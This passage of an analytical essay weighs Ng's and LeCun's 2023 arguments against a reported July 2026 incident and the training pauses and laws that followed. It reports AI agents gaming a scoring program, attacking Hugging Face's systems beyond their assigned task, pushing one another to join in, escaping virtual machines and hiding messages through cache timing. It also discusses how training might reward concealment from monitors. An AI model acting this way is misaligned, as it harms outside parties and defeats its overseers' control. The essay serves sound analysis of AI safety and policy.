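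His claim held up in part, since harm did appear on a small scale. Whether people can correct it is undecided, because the repairs had not prevented a recurrence by September and OpenAI was still adding safeguards. A stricter version of the claim, that people correct small harms before they grow, failed in July.

### Leaky sandboxes or lost control?

Ng treated the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems when he spoke in New Delhi in October. LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that the agents had done what they were asked to do, in "leaky" sandboxes. This view holds that a company told powerful hacking programs to carry out attacks, gave some of them impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and failed to block their ways out of the sandboxes, and that the remedy is better tests and better containment.

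Good evidence supports this reading. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products could reduce the rate to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. In the records OpenAI tested, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

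Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but few people had suggested that the company ordered the attack. A company's good intentions are reassuring about its staff, but they don't show whether the staff had control of their agents.

LeCun's description is partly right. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, but the agents were instructed to use one specific flaw in one assigned target and to expect a failing mark if they used another method. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the user had authorised an attack on that target only. They did what the scoring program seemed to reward rather than what their makers had asked. Bengio was warning about this difference when he made his comparison with contracts.

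The other reading is that OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, and that the same thing could happen with systems much harder to stop. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and in its report it traced the behaviour to training. In one run that helped to produce the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often as training went on. When this worked, they received a reward, which made them more likely to do it again. The staff hadn't intended to teach this habit, and they discovered it only by going back through the records.

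Better containment also seems an incomplete answer because the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it, although many had noted that it was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing one agent on its own would have missed this kind of pressure.

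Both readings are consistent with all these facts. Training can produce a dangerous tendency, and finding its cause is the first step in an ordinary engineering repair. The readings differ on whether such repairs will keep working as systems become more capable.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address that cause. METR's own investigation of the July attack did not cover these questions. METR also could not test how the research model behaved under different conditions, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

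Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring of the July test in work that Fortune described on 16 October. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scoring program caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of the Fortune article. Knox thought this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

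A short calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose success is worth 1 and honest failure is worth 0. Let p be the chance that a cheat succeeds unnoticed, and let c be the penalty for getting caught. The expected value of cheating is

p − (1 − p) × c

If c, the penalty for being caught cheating, is zero, cheating scores better on average than honest failure whenever p, the chance of not being caught, is above zero. If c is 1, cheating scores better only when p is above 50 per cent, and if c is 9, only when p is above 90 per cent. Engineers could change c in an afternoon, which supports Ng's view of the problem.

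But a penalty applies only to cheating that is caught. If the penalty is 9 and an agent learns to hide its cheating 95 per cent of the time, cheating becomes worthwhile again, and training may then reward concealment. Evaluations also don't normally change the model being tested. If the July scoring influenced the agents, they must already have learned to pursue such scores during training, so fixing one test would not be enough.

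Anthropic's experiments, described in the same article, suggest that a habit of exploiting loopholes can spread. After researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, it attacked systems outside its assignment in a simulated security exercise to get the right answers. Engineers may still be able to train the habit away. Fortune also counted more than 100 incidents in which agents left their test environments or attacked outside organisations, but the total doesn't show whether such incidents are becoming rarer relative to the amount of work agents do.

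A more direct experiment would give new agents the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks. Half the agents could report that a task was impossible and receive credit if they were right, while the other half would not have that option. If the engineering reading is correct, the first group should rarely attack other systems, and this should hold for unfamiliar tasks and more capable models. If that group kept finding new ways to cheat, or behaved well only when it detected the monitoring, that would support the fear that people are losing control of AI systems.

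Experimenters would also have to test separately whether agents resist shutdown. The July agents had plenty of access but, as far as METR could tell, paid little attention to the people who might stop them. In a properly isolated copy of the network, experimenters could let similar agents discover that responders were about to end an unfinished run. If the agents used stolen credentials to delay the responders, they would come much closer to what Ng meant by escape than any agent did in 2026.

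## Could a pause work, and was it enough to regulate products?

After the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training without a government order. In April 2023 Ng had told LeCun that asking laboratories to slow down was not practical because companies and countries were competing. He said a law to force them would be "terrible innovation policy", and he thought a six-month pause would make little difference. LeCun doubted that OpenAI's lead would last, and he wanted governments to regulate products but not research. Someone could accept these arguments and still fear that AI is uncontrollable.

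### Nobody paused in 2023

No leading laboratory announced the pause that the letter asked for, and no government imposed one. Google was training its Gemini model in May. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself, without an agreement with anyone. Ng's prediction held for the period the letter covered.

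A later decision by Anthropic is some evidence that Ng was right about the reason too. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a policy, only a company that is well ahead has a reason to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

The first big pause became public on 18 August, when *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Pressure to slow down then grew quickly. An open letter had already called for preparations to "pace the frontier", and the news from OpenAI left many people far more alarmed, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi). On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused his former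 employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

Four days later Amodei called for a slowdown himself. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

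| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Late September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
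| Anthropic | From November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei insisted no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. But the July attack had clearly influenced his thinking, because in September he gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors.

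These pauses refute the claim that no laboratory will ever stop training voluntarily, but not Ng's claim about a general pause. Each company stopped only part of its work, its rivals could carry on, and even six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months the signers wanted.

The companies now make much the same point. OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Amodei thinks only a law can get every company to comply. So they accept Ng's premise that competition prevents a voluntary general pause, but conclude that a law is needed, which is the conclusion he most wanted to avoid.

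The signers had also asked for a pause that outsiders could verify. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but OpenAI's post about the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is dated 23 October. A competitor that held off training because it thought OpenAI was still paused could have lost three weeks.

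Amodei's remedy is to put independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do this, but in December thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither had fully kept the promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

### Where the pauses stand in December 2026

OpenAI has resumed training its most capable models, but without internet access. It plans to keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not spelled out this condition. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow its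 releases.

Anthropic is still delaying pre-training, which will begin in January at the earliest. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also suspended the release of new frontier models to the public (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). Amodei describes his measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

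One of these experiments is a waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters a good deal. In an invented example, a new model arrives every 90 days and lets researchers work twice as fast as the old one did. If they don't wait before using it, they get 90 × 2 = 180 days' worth of work at the old speed before the next model arrives. With a 14-day wait they get 14 + 76 × 2 = 166, which is 8 per cent less. With a 60-day wait they get 60 + 30 × 2 = 120, a third less. This suggests that Anthropic's version would serve more as practice for a pause than as a way to slow research. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

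### Would six months have changed anything?

Ng thought half a year was trivial on a 50-year road to AGI. Amodei (2026) also dismisses a 2023 pause, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. He says researchers had little to study because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

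Amodei took the risk seriously enough to sign the extinction statement, but he also ran one of the companies that would have had to stop. His argument works well against a pause for laboratory research, but less well against the pause that the pause letter's signers proposed. They wanted to spend much of the time writing shared safety rules and arranging outside audits, neither of which requires a model that can deceive anyone. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei and Altman were still asking for both. Nobody can say whether a six-month pause in 2023 would have produced them, so the claim that it would have changed little is undecided.

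A much shorter pause in 2026 led OpenAI to make its training more secure. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its training environments, and they found flaws in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Agents also found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI patched the flaws and built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents could practise browsing without accessing live sites.

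Ng could reply that engineers can look for security holes without stopping work. They often can, but an agent able to leave its environment may do so while they are still looking. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but the total doesn't show how many were serious.

A six-month pause would also hold back a lot of progress now. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows about 3.2-fold in half a year, so a complete pause of that length would leave it at roughly a third of what it would otherwise have been. But some of that difference would disappear afterwards if companies used the pause to buy chips and collect ideas, then trained faster once it ended.

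### OpenAI's lead

LeCun said in April 2023 that OpenAI was slightly ahead because its many users gave it data for improving its models, and that its lead would not last. He was right. In METR's measurements, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the longest time horizon in November 2025, and OpenAI regained the lead in September 2026, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

Similar models also spread, as LeCun had expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may be wider on unfamiliar tasks, since developers can train models to do well on known benchmarks.

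The spread of models makes a partial pause less useful. If other developers are three months behind the leaders and only the leaders pause for six months, the others catch up halfway through. They may then slow down, because leading is harder than copying, but this is not guaranteed.

This is also Amodei's main argument against a full stop, and he still makes it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wants to combine a slower pace with limits on the export of advanced chips. thezvi agrees that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but complains that Amodei asserts that safe development is possible without explaining why. If Amodei is relying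 on the belief that AI can be built safely, he should oppose a pause even if China joined it, and he hasn't said whether he would.

### Why LeCun and Ng wanted rules on products

LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate AI products, as they do drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but he thought restricting research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He gave the example of the printing press, which the Ottoman Empire held back for religious and political reasons. In his telling, the empire became an intellectual backwater, while in Europe the press spread the Enlightenment after a couple of centuries of religious wars.

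He also argued that harm is very hard to identify before it occurs. A regulator can examine a medicine that is making patients ill, but has to guess what an experiment will lead to. Ng added that governments would be slowing a technology they didn't fully understand.

These are good arguments against banning research, but they are weaker against requiring containment or accident reports, because neither limits what researchers can learn.

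Ng agreed with LeCun, except that he accepted containment rules for recombinant DNA research. He did not support such rules for AI, because he saw no realistic risk that AI would escape.

The July attack weakens that reason. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a law that applied only to products offered to the public would not have covered it. The agents still broke into the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Ng can fairly answer that OpenAI could switch its agents off, whereas nobody can switch off a virus. That makes AI research less dangerous than the most dangerous biology, but laboratories also take precautions to contain germs that doctors can treat.

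LeCun might answer that OpenAI was not really doing research. In 2023 he called its work product development because it was secretive and aimed at profit, and he left open whether governments should ever stop such development. If training an unreleased model counts as product development, his rule could allow much regulation inside AI companies. But he also wanted regulators to deal with products "made available to the public", and the July model was never released.

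Another advantage of product regulation is that other laws already cover much of what it leaves out. A company whose experiment damages somebody's computers may have to pay for the damage, whether or not it has a product. Amodei wants to keep this liability but thinks it isn't enough by itself, and he is surely right about the largest disasters.

### From release to training

The companies' proposals moved from products towards research during 2026. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and asked for compulsory outside tests before release, with the government able to block any model that failed (The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026)). LeCun had used aircraft as an example of sensible product regulation three years earlier.

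By November, Amodei wanted the law to apply much sooner. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had similarly proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those engineers prepare for nuclear plants, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

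A rule on training also has to specify which training it covers. The signers of the pause letter left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined, and the problem is still unsolved. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, but has proposed no figures. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next words)

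A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better scores lower. The measure is precise and hard to dispute, at least if everyone tests on the same text. But the habits behind the July attack came from reinforcement learning, which rewards actions rather than predictions, so two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently. OpenAI does propose combining perplexity with other tests and making further progress depend on how well people can monitor the models.

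### Laws that already reach inside a laboratory

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends regulation somewhat beyond products. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but the law does not let California stop a training run.

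Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the July attack caused neither. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that prepared to fool a scoring program met that test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

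A recital in the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among systemic risks. Constantin observes that the same recital includes both the engineering risks that Ng wants to prioritise and the one that Ng calls fiction. But a recital explains the law and imposes no duties, and legislators can be wrong about what is dangerous. The act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, although a company that intends to sell a model has to consider its risks during development. A model meant only for research would largely fall outside the act.

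So none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to get permission for the July test. The American laws come closer to what Amodei now proposes, but they rely on companies to assess themselves honestly. thezvi doubts that regulators can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another of its own.

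### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Andreessen, LeCun and Ng suspected that some people warning about AI had something to gain. Andreessen's essay compares the campaign for AI regulation to the one for the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. He casts as bootleggers the executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of wanting this protection in October 2023. Ng told the senators that December that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He repeated the charge in September 2026, when he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science".

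The charge has some support. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models, and a company with many lawyers can get a licence more easily. Anthropic's financial interest is larger now. It raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, 11 days before Amodei published his second essay.

But the companies' lobbying doesn't fit the charge very well. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers take precautions before they began to train a model. LeCun, Ng, and Andreessen's firm also opposed it, so OpenAI and its accusers were on the same side of the bill that came closest to the pause letter's demands. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then judged that its benefits probably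 outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would apply only to frontier companies, so they would barely affect small competitors. They would leave states free to pass stricter laws and give companies no protection from lawsuits. They could hold back a rival that was about to catch up with Anthropic, but they would hold back Anthropic too. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would also bind the leading companies first (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*).

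Altman and Brockman also want shared standards so that careful developers don't suffer "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. This is openly a commercial interest, but a sincerely worried company would ask for the same thing, so the request isn't evidence of either motive. Ng regarded the public alarm that September as a publicity campaign, but Constantin reports that her publication had found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination.

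If Ng is right about the motive, a reasonable listener can work out how much less the warnings should count:

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. If companies are three times as likely to warn when the danger is real, a warning raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If they would issue the same warning either way because it is good for business, the probability stays at 20 per cent. It would fall only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which none of the three critics has argued.

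At most, then, the accusation of self-interest makes the companies' warnings worthless as evidence. The critics' reassurances should be discounted equally, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and LeCun chairs one that hopes to replace language models. A delayed model is better evidence of real concern than a call for legislation, because costly actions are harder to fake than essays. The records of the July attack are better evidence still, because investigators from outside OpenAI have read many of them.
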